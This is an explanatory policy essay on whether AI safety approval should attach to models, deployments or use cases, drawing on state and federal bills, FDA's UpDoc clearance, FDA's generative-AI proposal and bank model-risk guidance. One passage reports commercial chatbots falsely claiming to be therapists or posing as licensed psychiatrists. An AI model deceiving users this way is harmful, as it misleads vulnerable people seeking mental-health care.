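# Should Safety Approval of AI Attach to the Model, the Deployment or the Use?

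## What can be approved, from model to use

In safety approval, a regulator, an outside assessor or the organisation that makes a product decides that it meets a safety standard before it may be sold or used. Medicines and aircraft have needed a regulator's approval for decades, and legislators are now looking for an equivalent for artificial intelligence. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), state lawmakers in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems.

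For a medicine, it is fairly clear that the regulator should approve a substance at a particular dose for a particular condition. With AI, there is no such obvious thing to approve. The same trained model can be used in hundreds of products from unrelated makers, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

Suppose a company, the developer, trains a general-purpose model. Such a model can do many tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. The model ends up in five places.

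| Product | What surrounds the model | Who can use it | What they use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | A web page, standing instructions, content filters | Anyone with an account | Whatever they type |
| Insulin coach | A phone app, a feed from a glucose sensor, dosing limits | People with diabetes | Advice on insulin doses |
| Applicant ranker | A link to an employer's recruitment records | Recruiters at firms that buy it | Putting job applicants in order |
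| Coding agent | Access to files and the power to run programs | Programmers | Writing and changing software over many steps |
| In-house assistant | The developer's own code and research papers | The developer's staff | Much of their daily work |

All five rows in the table have the same model. A model consists of weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and an architecture, which determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. A system is a model together with the instructions, tools, filters and interface around it, so each row describes a different system.

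The line between model and system has been hard to draw in practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found that most official definitions descend from those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, whose successive revisions blurred the boundary further. The paper instead treats a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. That includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of extra weights that a firm trains and attaches to someone else's model. The standing instructions belong to the system, as does a database from which the product fetches documents. Filters are harder to classify, because some are simple rules and others are small neural networks with weights of their own. On this test, the insulin coach's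 maker leaves the model unchanged if it connects the sensor and writes some instructions, but changes it if it trains an adapter on diabetes records.

Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why the distinction between model and deployment matters. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because the parts they had added elicited the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to build it, and allowed the service back once OpenAI had added disclosures. By then, however, the data may have been embedded in the model's weights, which website notices could not change.

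Companies' terms do not make clear what is being approved either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, and developers often sell weights, filters and instructions together as a "model". A regulator that approves "the model" may therefore be approving the weights alone or the weights with the filters switched on. The difference matters a lot if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave the filters off.

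Deploying a system means making it available to particular people under particular conditions. If a company offers the insulin coach to 200 patients at a clinic where a nurse watches the readings, then sells the identical app to everyone, it has deployed one system twice. Use inside the company that built the system is also deployment, though the law does not always use the word that way. In the EU AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use (European Commission, *Article 3*). But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, an explanatory passage of the Act, explains that the duties for models are not meant to apply to a company's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The most capable models, those with "systemic risk", keep their duties even then.

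A use case is a stated task in a stated setting, such as ranking applicants for nursing jobs at a hospital. The Act's nearest term is "intended purpose", which covers the use that the provider (whoever places the system on the market) describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The insulin coach has one use case, while the chatbot has too many to count. People can also pursue a use case without the product built for it. For example, a recruiter with no budget for screening software can paste forty CVs into the public chatbot. The European Commission treats agents, such as the coding agent, which acts over many steps without a person approving each one, as covered by the existing definitions of system and model.

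The unit of approval is whatever the approval attaches to, which could be the model, one deployment of a system, a use case or the developer itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that much American regulation of finance and insurance attaches to the firm, while drug regulation attaches to each drug. An assessor approving the developer would look at how the company guards its weights, vets its staff and decides what to release.

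### Trigger, evidence and permission

The designers of an approval regime have to settle three things: what brings a product or company under it (the trigger), what the assessor examines (the evidence) and what a favourable decision allows (the permission). People tend to assume that the three match, and for the insulin coach they nearly would. The maker's claim that the app guides insulin doses would trigger the review, the assessor would examine how well it does so, and the permission would cover that app for that purpose.

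California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, applies to companies based on the size of the models they train, but the evidence it requires is mostly about the company. It covers any company that trains a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning, and imposes heavier duties if the company's yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. The company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and governs itself, and it must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. SB 53 is a disclosure law with penalties, and no official has to approve the release.

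SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so the in-house assistant never counts as deployed. The law still applies to it, because a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. An insulin coach that gives one patient a fatal dose does not meet the law's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

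A legislature could add a permission requirement to the same law. It could keep the size trigger, have a regulator review the company's procedures, and let a favourable decision cover the release of the one model that met the trigger. The decision could instead cover every model the company trains in the next year, or only release through the company's own servers, where it can watch for abuse. The trigger and the evidence would be the same in each version, but the unit of approval would be a model, a developer or a deployment, respectively. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a mixture of this sort, in which a model's properties determine whether the company is covered and the rules then apply to the company's whole conduct. They would prefer a trigger based on the company's spending, but regard the mixture as a possible step towards it.

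Some drafts combine several triggers. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that its sponsor has since revised, would have required developers that passed 10^26 operations to report on their models and on safety incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, those that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have had to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and register. That version also had a government official license the independent organisations that verify developers' work, a licence that did not attach to any model, deployment, use case or developer, as *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out.

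Separating what triggers a review, what is examined and what the approval covers helps avoid confusion. Someone can think training compute is a poor trigger and still want the model examined. They can also want the model examined without thinking that one good result should cover every use of it.

### Approval beforehand, liability afterwards

Approval comes before any harm, while liability is settled afterward. If the insulin coach recommends ten units when two were right, a court decides who pays. Curl and Rozenshtein divide AI policy the same way, with licensing and testing before release in one group and incident reports and orders to take content down in the other. They put liability partly in both, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to build more carefully before anyone is harmed.

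Whether checks in advance or liability afterwards works better depends on the harm. Checks in advance suit irreversible or fast harms, because compensation does little for a patient who has died, and an attack on a power grid may be over before a court can act. But they require somebody to predict the harm, and the resulting rules can easily be too broad. The developer pays for checks in advance and passes the cost to its customers, while liability leaves the loss with the victim until a claim succeeds. Someone the applicant ranker places ninetieth, for example, may never learn that software did the ranking, and each applicant's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit even if the total is large.

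Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, states the objection to acting early in the title of his opinion piece, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). The comparison suits punishment better than permission. Surgeons need a licence before their first operation, and people don't regard that requirement as punishment for malpractice they haven't committed.

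Rules can also be use-based or conduct-based. A use-based rule applies to AI in a particular task, while a conduct-based rule forbids an act whatever tool the person used. Dean Ball drew this distinction in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* in May 2024, after OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot that guessed a researcher's mood through a phone camera. The EU AI Act prohibits the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban doesn't cover a manager who reads the same face unaided. For the applicant ranker, a use-based rule might require bias tests before an employer may buy it. A conduct-based rule would forbid discrimination in hiring, whether by software or by a manager.

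Only use-based rules leave room for approval, because conduct-based rules prohibit acts such as fraud and leave nothing to approve. Writers on the subject often confuse the two. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues for rules on use. But its example is that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer and does not regulate how hammers are made, which supports conduct-based rules. Taken literally, the title suggests something much closer to the EU's approach.

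### Uses that nobody foresaw

Nobody can approve a use case that nobody has stated, and with a general-purpose model a great deal goes unstated, for quite different reasons.

Some uses are easy to predict but nobody listed them, as with the recruiter and the forty CVs. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but an employee does it anyway. Under the EU AI Act, the employer might then count as the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of one, without knowing it. The Act calls this sort of behaviour "reasonably foreseeable misuse". When the product already has approval for something else, the usual term is off-label use, which comes from medicine. A longer list of uses would cover these cases.

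A list of uses can't include one that nobody has imagined. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that advanced models may open up entirely new forms of scientific, commercial and military activity, and doubt that legislators, who are mostly generalists, will foresee them. Tests of what a model can do might still reveal the ability behind an unimagined use.

Users sometimes hide what they are using a model for. An intruder can tell a coding agent that the network under attack belongs to their employer, which has asked for a security test. Even a developer who foresaw such break-ins cannot tell which requests are part of one, because legitimate testing requires the same abilities. Curl and Rozenshtein make a similar point about phishing, where the ability that produces fraudulent emails also drafts ordinary marketing copy. An approval for "security testing" would not stop an intruder who lies about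 the purpose, even though it accurately describes what honest customers do.

### Who argues for what

The main dispute is over which unit regulation should mainly target. Two proposals now before the US Congress focus on the model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company may release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would have government evaluators test models before deployment inside or outside the company. Neither is law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Perault, whose argument about blurring is described above, favours targeting uses. So does *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), an academic paper that would have regulators choose their targets by what AI systems do and what follows from it. Most American state bills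 lean the same way, at least in not regulating how AI systems are built, according to the International Center for Law and Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*. The EU has rules for both models and uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan would target large developers, a change for Ball, who favoured conduct-based rules in 2024. Few of these people want to regulate only one unit. Ball and Ramakrishnan keep a smaller role for rules on models and uses, and the academic paper accepts technical properties as a basis for scrutiny in narrow circumstances.

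## Approving one medical use at a time

A real counterpart to the insulin coach is UpDoc, a phone app that tells people with type 2 diabetes how to adjust their insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it onto the market in December 2025. According to the company, patients talk to the app through a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. FDA's decision covers the app for that one purpose and does not separately authorize the language model. American device regulation has worked this way since Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976.

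### From a claim to a route

The process starts with what the maker says the product is for. Software is a medical device in American law if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that FDA does not usually regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling or billing. FDA judges intent from labels, advertising and the maker's other statements, and can also consider how the maker designs and sells the product. Identical programs can therefore have different legal status. A program that organizes glucose readings for a clinic's records is administrative software, but it becomes a medical device once its maker advertises it for deciding insulin doses.

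The claims also determine what FDA will judge the device against. The maker writes "indications for use", a short statement of which patients the device is for, what condition they have and what the device does for them. FDA then assigns the device to one of three risk classes. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. The rest have three main routes to market.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | Result |
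|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), named after a section of the law | A comparable device is already legally on sale | The new device has the same intended use, and any new technology leaves it as safe and effective as the old one | FDA "clears" the device |
| De Novo | Nothing comparable is on sale, and the risk is low or moderate | The device is reasonably safe and effective under controls that FDA sets, often with clinical data | FDA "grants" the request and creates a category that later makers can use for 510(k) comparisons |
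| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk (class III) | The device is reasonably safe and effective on its own evidence, normally including clinical trials | FDA "approves" that device |

FDA uses "approval" only for the last route, but on every route the maker needs a favourable decision from FDA before selling the device.

The evidence required depends on the route. A 510(k) applicant has to show that its device is as good as an older one (the "predicate"). FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparison with a still older device, so the clinical evidence can come from a device several comparisons back. A De Novo applicant has no predicate. In 2018, FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, relying on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Later makers of similar software could name IDx-DR as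 their predicate.

Each permission covers one maker's product for its stated indications. Doctors may still use the device off-label, but the maker may not promote it for those uses.

### UpDoc's clearance

UpDoc filed for 510(k) clearance on 29 September 2025, and FDA cleared the app 85 days later. The app is indicated for adults diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. It is available only on prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. A clinician enters a treatment plan through a web portal, choosing the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, by voice or through a connected glucose sensor, and the app replies with instructions based on the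 plan.

The predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates a patient's next insulin dose from a clinician's prescription. FDA judged the intended use, the users and the setting to be the same. According to the summary by UpDoc's maker, which accompanies the clearance letter (FDA, 2025), the main differences are that UpDoc lets patients enter data by voice or chat instead of a keypad, takes account of symptoms, and can lock itself and send the patient to a doctor. Both products are in FDA's category for drug dose calculators, under a regulation written for devices that predict lung function.

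FDA's decision summary lists "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable", and the company wrote in its summary that "No clinical testing was performed." FDA therefore had no trial showing that patients who use UpDoc control their glucose better, or have fewer dangerous lows, than patients who don't. The 510(k) route does not require such a trial if other evidence supports the comparison with a legally marketed device.

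"Not applicable" also appears under "Non-Clinical Performance", although the company did test the software and its cybersecurity, and ran studies in which patients and clinicians tried to carry out the critical tasks safely. FDA describes the usability studies and the software documentation under a separate heading, but does not give the number of participants or their error rates. An outsider can therefore see what kind of evidence FDA accepted but not how strong it was.

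The decision summary does not contain the words "language model", "generative" or "artificial intelligence". The closest term is "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)", which refers to one part of the cloud software. Six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced that its app was the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. But in September 2026 a spokesperson for FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces content such as text and images.

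Both statements can be true if the department counts only devices whose medical function is generative. UpDoc's medical function is a dose calculation, and the language model handles the conversation. This explanation is only an inference from the documents. The published record does not show whether FDA's reviewers examined how often the conversational part mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty".

### What the fixed rules did for the reviewers

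A language model will respond to almost anything a patient says, so no reviewer could check all of its possible responses. UpDoc's designers avoided this problem by not letting the model set the dose. The law firm Steptoe describes the dosing logic as a locked, deterministic algorithm, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

Suppose a patient takes 30 units of insulin a day, and a week of morning readings is above the target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL. The patient tells the app the latest reading and the dose taken. The conversational part records the numbers, and a separate program applies the clinician's rule to them. Unless the clinician has chosen otherwise, that program cannot change the dose by more than 20%, so the new dose can be at most 36 units. It also must wait three to ten days before another increase, depending on the insulin. If the patient mentions a symptom that the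 plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

This makes an open-ended technology work much like a calculator with a conversational interface. The relevant inputs are a few numbers and a list of symptoms, and the outputs are a dose and standard warnings. An engineer can test such a program thoroughly, and a reviewer can sensibly compare it with d-Nav.

The language model can still cause harm by giving the fixed rules wrong inputs. If it records a reading of 250 when the patient said 150, the rules will calculate the wrong dose even though they are working correctly. The 20% limit makes a single mistake less dangerous, but several readings recorded too high could raise the dose week after week.

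The design also works only where medicine already has an accepted rule. Clinicians adjusted insulin by protocol long before there were language models, so the designers could put the protocol in ordinary code. Medicine has no comparable formula for deciding whether vague chest pain needs an ambulance, and most of what people want from a medical chatbot is closer to that kind of judgment. Steptoe expects later applicants to give the model a little more of the decision with each product. At some point the comparison with a dose calculator would fail, because a model that chooses the dose itself raises safety questions that d-Nav did not. The maker would then have to find a closer predicate or use one of the other routes.

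### Changing a cleared device

Software changes often, and a new application for each update would be slow. FDA therefore lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the application for a device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make and the tests each must pass. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

FDA's decision summary for UpDoc announces six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's own summary also has five.

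| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The default glucose range, the maximum dose a clinician can set, which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, updated dose ranges |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales that match the dose to the current reading |
| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin, new layouts and colours |
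| Ways of entering data | Apple's health app, new glucose sensors, more voice commands |

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. The updated software must pass all of its automated tests, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. Some of the changes are still substantial, since carbohydrate counting adds a new input to the dose calculation and raising the maximum dose matters more than changing a colour. The company describes the new dosing features as an expansion within the logic that FDA cleared. That is reasonable for a feature that d-Nav already has, but the claim depends on how broadly "within" is read.

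For changes outside the plan, the ordinary rule requires the maker to file again if it makes a major change to the intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Offering UpDoc to people with type 1 diabetes would need a new application, and letting the language model choose doses almost certainly would too. In its clearance letter, FDA warns that selling a device after such a change without filing would make it "adulterated" and "misbranded", which is unlawful.

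No category in the plan covers replacing the language model with a newer one. The company would have to judge for itself whether the replacement could significantly affect safety. If it decided the replacement could not, it would record its reasons and release the update. FDA can inspect those records, but it would not have approved the new model before patients used it. Developers of general-purpose models release new versions every few months, so makers of similar products will face this decision often.

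### How cleared AI devices have fared

UpDoc joined a long list of authorised devices with an AI component. MedTech Dive reported more than 1,500 in September 2026, and *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the number at about 1,600 in the same month. Radiology accounts for the largest share, and most devices came through the 510(k) route. Almost all of them do narrow jobs, such as flagging a possible bleed on a brain scan.

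Two studies from 2025 looked at what happened to such devices after FDA authorised them. Lee, Patel and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024 against its recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had 182 recalls between them. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data.

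That pattern fits the worry that comparing a device with an older one can miss faults that a clinical test would catch, but does not prove it. Many of the 950 devices had been on sale for only a year or two, so only early recalls could be counted for them. Publicly traded companies accounted for most of the recalls, but large companies sell more devices and may also be better at noticing faults. A recall can be a software patch rather than a withdrawal, and it does not mean that a patient was harmed.

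*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lin, Jain and colleagues, reviews the public summaries of 691 devices that FDA had cleared by July 2023. Nearly half of the summaries did not describe a study design, and about 95% gave no demographic information about the patients whose data the makers had used. Fewer than 2% reported a randomised trial. The researchers found 113 recalls of 40 devices, a rate close to the one Lee and colleagues reported. FDA's reviewers see more than the public summaries contain, so some of the missing evidence may be in the agency's files, but a hospital choosing between two products has only the summaries.

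### Products that stay outside

This applies only to devices, and a maker can often keep its product from being one. Congress has excluded some software by statute since 2016. Software that supports a clinician's decision is not a device if it meets several conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images or signals and that the clinician can check the basis of a recommendation rather than simply rely on it.

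In January 2026 FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion. Under the earlier version, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exclusion's other conditions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the main question under the guidance is still whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients, so UpDoc could not have used it.

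In the same month, FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products, which are low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. The new version is more lenient toward wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, if the maker offers the estimates for wellness only. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive said that FDA had loosened the wellness exemption but not its treatment of software that is clearly a device.

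In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors that analyses a user's readings and offers personal wellness advice. Dexcom said the feature needed no submission to FDA. UpDoc also applies generative AI to glucose readings, but it tells patients how much insulin to take and had to get clearance.

A general chatbot can fall even further outside FDA review. Its maker offers it for writing, coding and conversation and makes no medical claim, so FDA has no medical intended use to review. People still use it for medicine. Someone with diabetes can type in a week of readings and ask how much insulin to take, and the answer comes from a language model without the safeguards of a clinician's plan or a 20% limit.

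Mental health is the clearest example of the gap. According to Steptoe, FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health, yet OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. At a 2025 meeting of FDA's advisers, the researcher William Agnew said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Because these claims appear in the chatbot's output rather than its maker's marketing, a system based on the maker's claims handles them awkwardly. FDA could argue that a product's design shows a medical purpose regardless of its advertising, but commercial chatbots remain outside its oversight.

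States have turned to bans and lawsuits, none of which involves checking a product before release. Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025, and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. Pennsylvania has sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that its bots posed as licensed psychiatrists.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. She added that nobody wants to be the guinea pig.

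### FDA's competency proposal

On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and FDA leaves open whether its existing legal powers would cover the paper's ideas.

The paper starts from a problem with how FDA tests software. The agency has traditionally used a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the range of both may be too large for this to be practical when a device holds a conversation (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). UpDoc's designers avoided the problem by narrowing the medical task. The paper is about devices whose task can't be narrowed, or whose makers don't want to narrow it.

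FDA suggests borrowing from the way medicine assesses doctors. Medical schools and licensing boards test a sample of a new doctor's knowledge and skill, since they cannot observe every possible case. The doctor then practises under supervision for a while, and checks continue afterwards. A device would go through two stages before sale. In the first, "benchmarking", the maker would run the device on standard tests of clinical knowledge, reasoning, safe behaviour and communication. In the second, "clinical confirmation", the maker would show that the device works with real patients or their data. Arnold & Porter lists options for this second stage, from replaying old cases to running a full prospective study. One is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside clinicians in a working clinic but does not affect anyone's care.

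How much evidence a maker needs would depend on risk, which FDA would judge on two scales. The first is how independently the device acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Estimating someone's future risk of heart disease is at the low end of the first scale, and telling a patient to go to the emergency room is higher. UpDoc would probably count as directing action, and its wrong outputs could have severe consequences. FDA also points out that a chatbot can move up the first scale within one conversation, from giving general information to giving instructions.

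Under this approach, the maker would have to test the final product as patients will encounter it, rather than the foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath) alone. The model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information about it for device makers to cite, but according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the filing would not authorise the model for any medical use.

Language models' uneven abilities weaken the comparison with doctors. An exam that samples a fraction of medicine works reasonably well for people because a person who can answer the hard questions can nearly always answer the easy ones. But a language model can do very well on a licensing exam and then stumble on a question that a nurse would find trivial, so a good score on a sample is weaker evidence of how it will do on the rest. This is more a reason to use larger and more unusual test sets, and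 to confirm results clinically, than to reject the whole approach.

Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA does not explain how to set a passing threshold for a device whose answers vary. Makers are supposed to set that threshold in advance, based on what the device is designed to do, and Lenz thinks the question of how to set it should come before any discussion of test methods. Lenz also notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are more or less new names for steps that device makers already follow.

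FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals or have clinicians review samples of the device's output. Monitoring matters more for these devices than for a scan reader with fixed weights, because the underlying model's developer can update the model without the device maker doing anything. Current quality rules require a maker to retest after it changes the design, but Lenz points out that performance could drift without such a change.

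Lenz doubts that the exchange will happen, because FDA has offered something similar in its guidance on weighing benefits against risks but has been reluctant to follow through. There is some reason for that reluctance, since monitoring finds faults only after patients have encountered them, and recall figures show that many AI devices have needed correction in their first year.

### What the commenters wanted

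FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objects to the term "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability that no test has shown. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA to test specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when a case needs a doctor, under a defined intended use. This follows the older approach of approving one use at a time, but with smaller units. It would give reviewers clearer results than a broad exam, but a conversational device can always encounter a task that nobody listed for testing.

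The Chamber supports the two risk scales for thinking about evidence, but not as a new system of classes that would decide a device's regulatory route. It wants worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar products differently. It also warns that sharp lines between categories would lead manufacturers to design around the lines instead of around the risk. Levy Friedman's account suggests that something like this already happens at the line between devices and non-devices, which the discussion paper does not move.

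Another dispute is over who is responsible for a device once it is in use. FDA had asked how to divide the monitoring among makers, hospitals, clinicians and others. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in September that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools they use.

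Device makers had resisted extra monitoring before this round. Healthcare Dive reported that the trade group AdvaMed, commenting on an earlier FDA request, argued that existing quality rules were enough and that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation. The disagreement over routes also predates this round. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed thought FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

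Some lawyers question whether FDA has any authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors and FDA regulates products. A device that passes something like a medical exam and then treats patients on its own could fall under either system.

Firm rules may take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance came years later. In the meantime, policy developed through individual decisions. For example, FDA accepted the first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them. If generative AI follows the same course, the next applicants will be able to study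 UpDoc's clearance long before they have guidance.

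## Approving a model for a stated purpose in banks and government agencies

The FDA decides whether a medical app may go on sale for its stated use. When an American bank wants to use a model, the bank's own staff usually make the equivalent decision, approving the model for a stated purpose, and government examiners periodically check how well they do it. Federal agencies approve their own uses of AI in much the same way. Internal reviewers can see a model working in its actual setting, which the FDA rarely can, but they work for the organisation that wants to use it.

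Bankers use the word "model" more broadly than AI developers do. Under the current US guidance, a model is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. A formula that predicts which borrowers will default is a model even if it doesn't use machine learning. The definition excludes fixed rules, such as refusing applicants under 18, and spreadsheets that only add up columns.

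### From a stated purpose to a new one

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued that guidance in April 2026. The full text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which bankers call SR 26-2. The regulators describe good practice and leave the details to each bank, but the steps they describe form a recognisable cycle.

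Suppose a bank wants a model that estimates how likely a credit card applicant is to default within a year. The developers first write down that purpose, because it determines which data they need and how they should test the model. They then try the model on applicants whose records they did not use to build it, and on applicants from a different period, because a model can fit old data well and still predict badly. They may also compare it with other methods, and the people who will use it can question results that look odd.

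Validators then check whether the model performs as expected and where its limits are. They examine whether its design, data and assumptions suit the purpose, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. If the model predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 customers and 500 defaulted, the bank would have to find out why and might have to adjust or rebuild the model.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The regulators allow exceptions, for example when the business need is urgent. The bank should then tell the people involved about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. In effect this is a provisional approval, and the bank itself decides what counts as urgent.

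The main safeguard against a bank approving any model it likes is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to criticise it, and have enough standing in the organisation for others to act on what they find.

After a bank approves the card model, it adds the model to an inventory of those it is using or developing. The inventory helps the bank see risks that no single review would reveal. For example, the card model and the mortgage model might both assume that unemployment stays low, so a recession would make both wrong at once. The bank also keeps monitoring the card model because its customers, products and markets will change.

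A few years later, the lending department might want to use the same model for small-business loans. The weights or formula would be identical, but the bank approved the model for credit card applicants. The Federal Reserve says sound practice involves considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing whether the existing controls are enough. This wording is mild, but a bank is still better placed to catch a new use than FDA is, because the people proposing it work for the same bank as the people who would review it. A doctor who uses a device off-label doesn't have to tell FDA.

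Banks buy many of their models, and a vendor may keep the code and training data secret. Regulators still consider validating these products, whether by the bank or an outside party, an important part of managing the risk. A bank can validate a model that predicts loan defaults without seeing the code, because it eventually learns who defaulted. Validating a tool that drafts advice to customers is much harder, because nobody may ever find out whether the advice was good.

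### Why the same model can pass at one bank and fail at another

The regulators define "model risk" as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may result from decisions based on their output. It depends partly on the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and with the number of assumptions behind it. It also depends on the model's materiality, which combines two things:

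- **Exposure** is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
- **Purpose** is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally ranks above one that does neither.

There is no formula for combining them, and each bank draws its own line between material and immaterial models. Two banks might therefore treat the same default model from the same vendor differently.

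| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Choosing which existing customers get a card offer by post | Deciding mortgage applications and forecasting losses |
| Loans affected | $200 million | $40 billion |
| Cost of a bad error | Wasted postage and some bad debts | Large losses and a wrong picture of the bank's health |
| Reasonable review | Record the model and watch for changes in its use | Full validation, independent challenge and frequent monitoring |

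Bank A could reasonably accept a model it only partly understands, but Bank B could not, and it might reject the model for the same gaps in the vendor's documents that Bank A accepted. The model may also be less accurate at Bank B. If the vendor built it on the records of salaried city workers and Bank B lends mostly to farmers, whose income arrives once or twice a year, good results at Bank A are weak evidence that the model will work well at Bank B. Approving the model alone would hide these differences.

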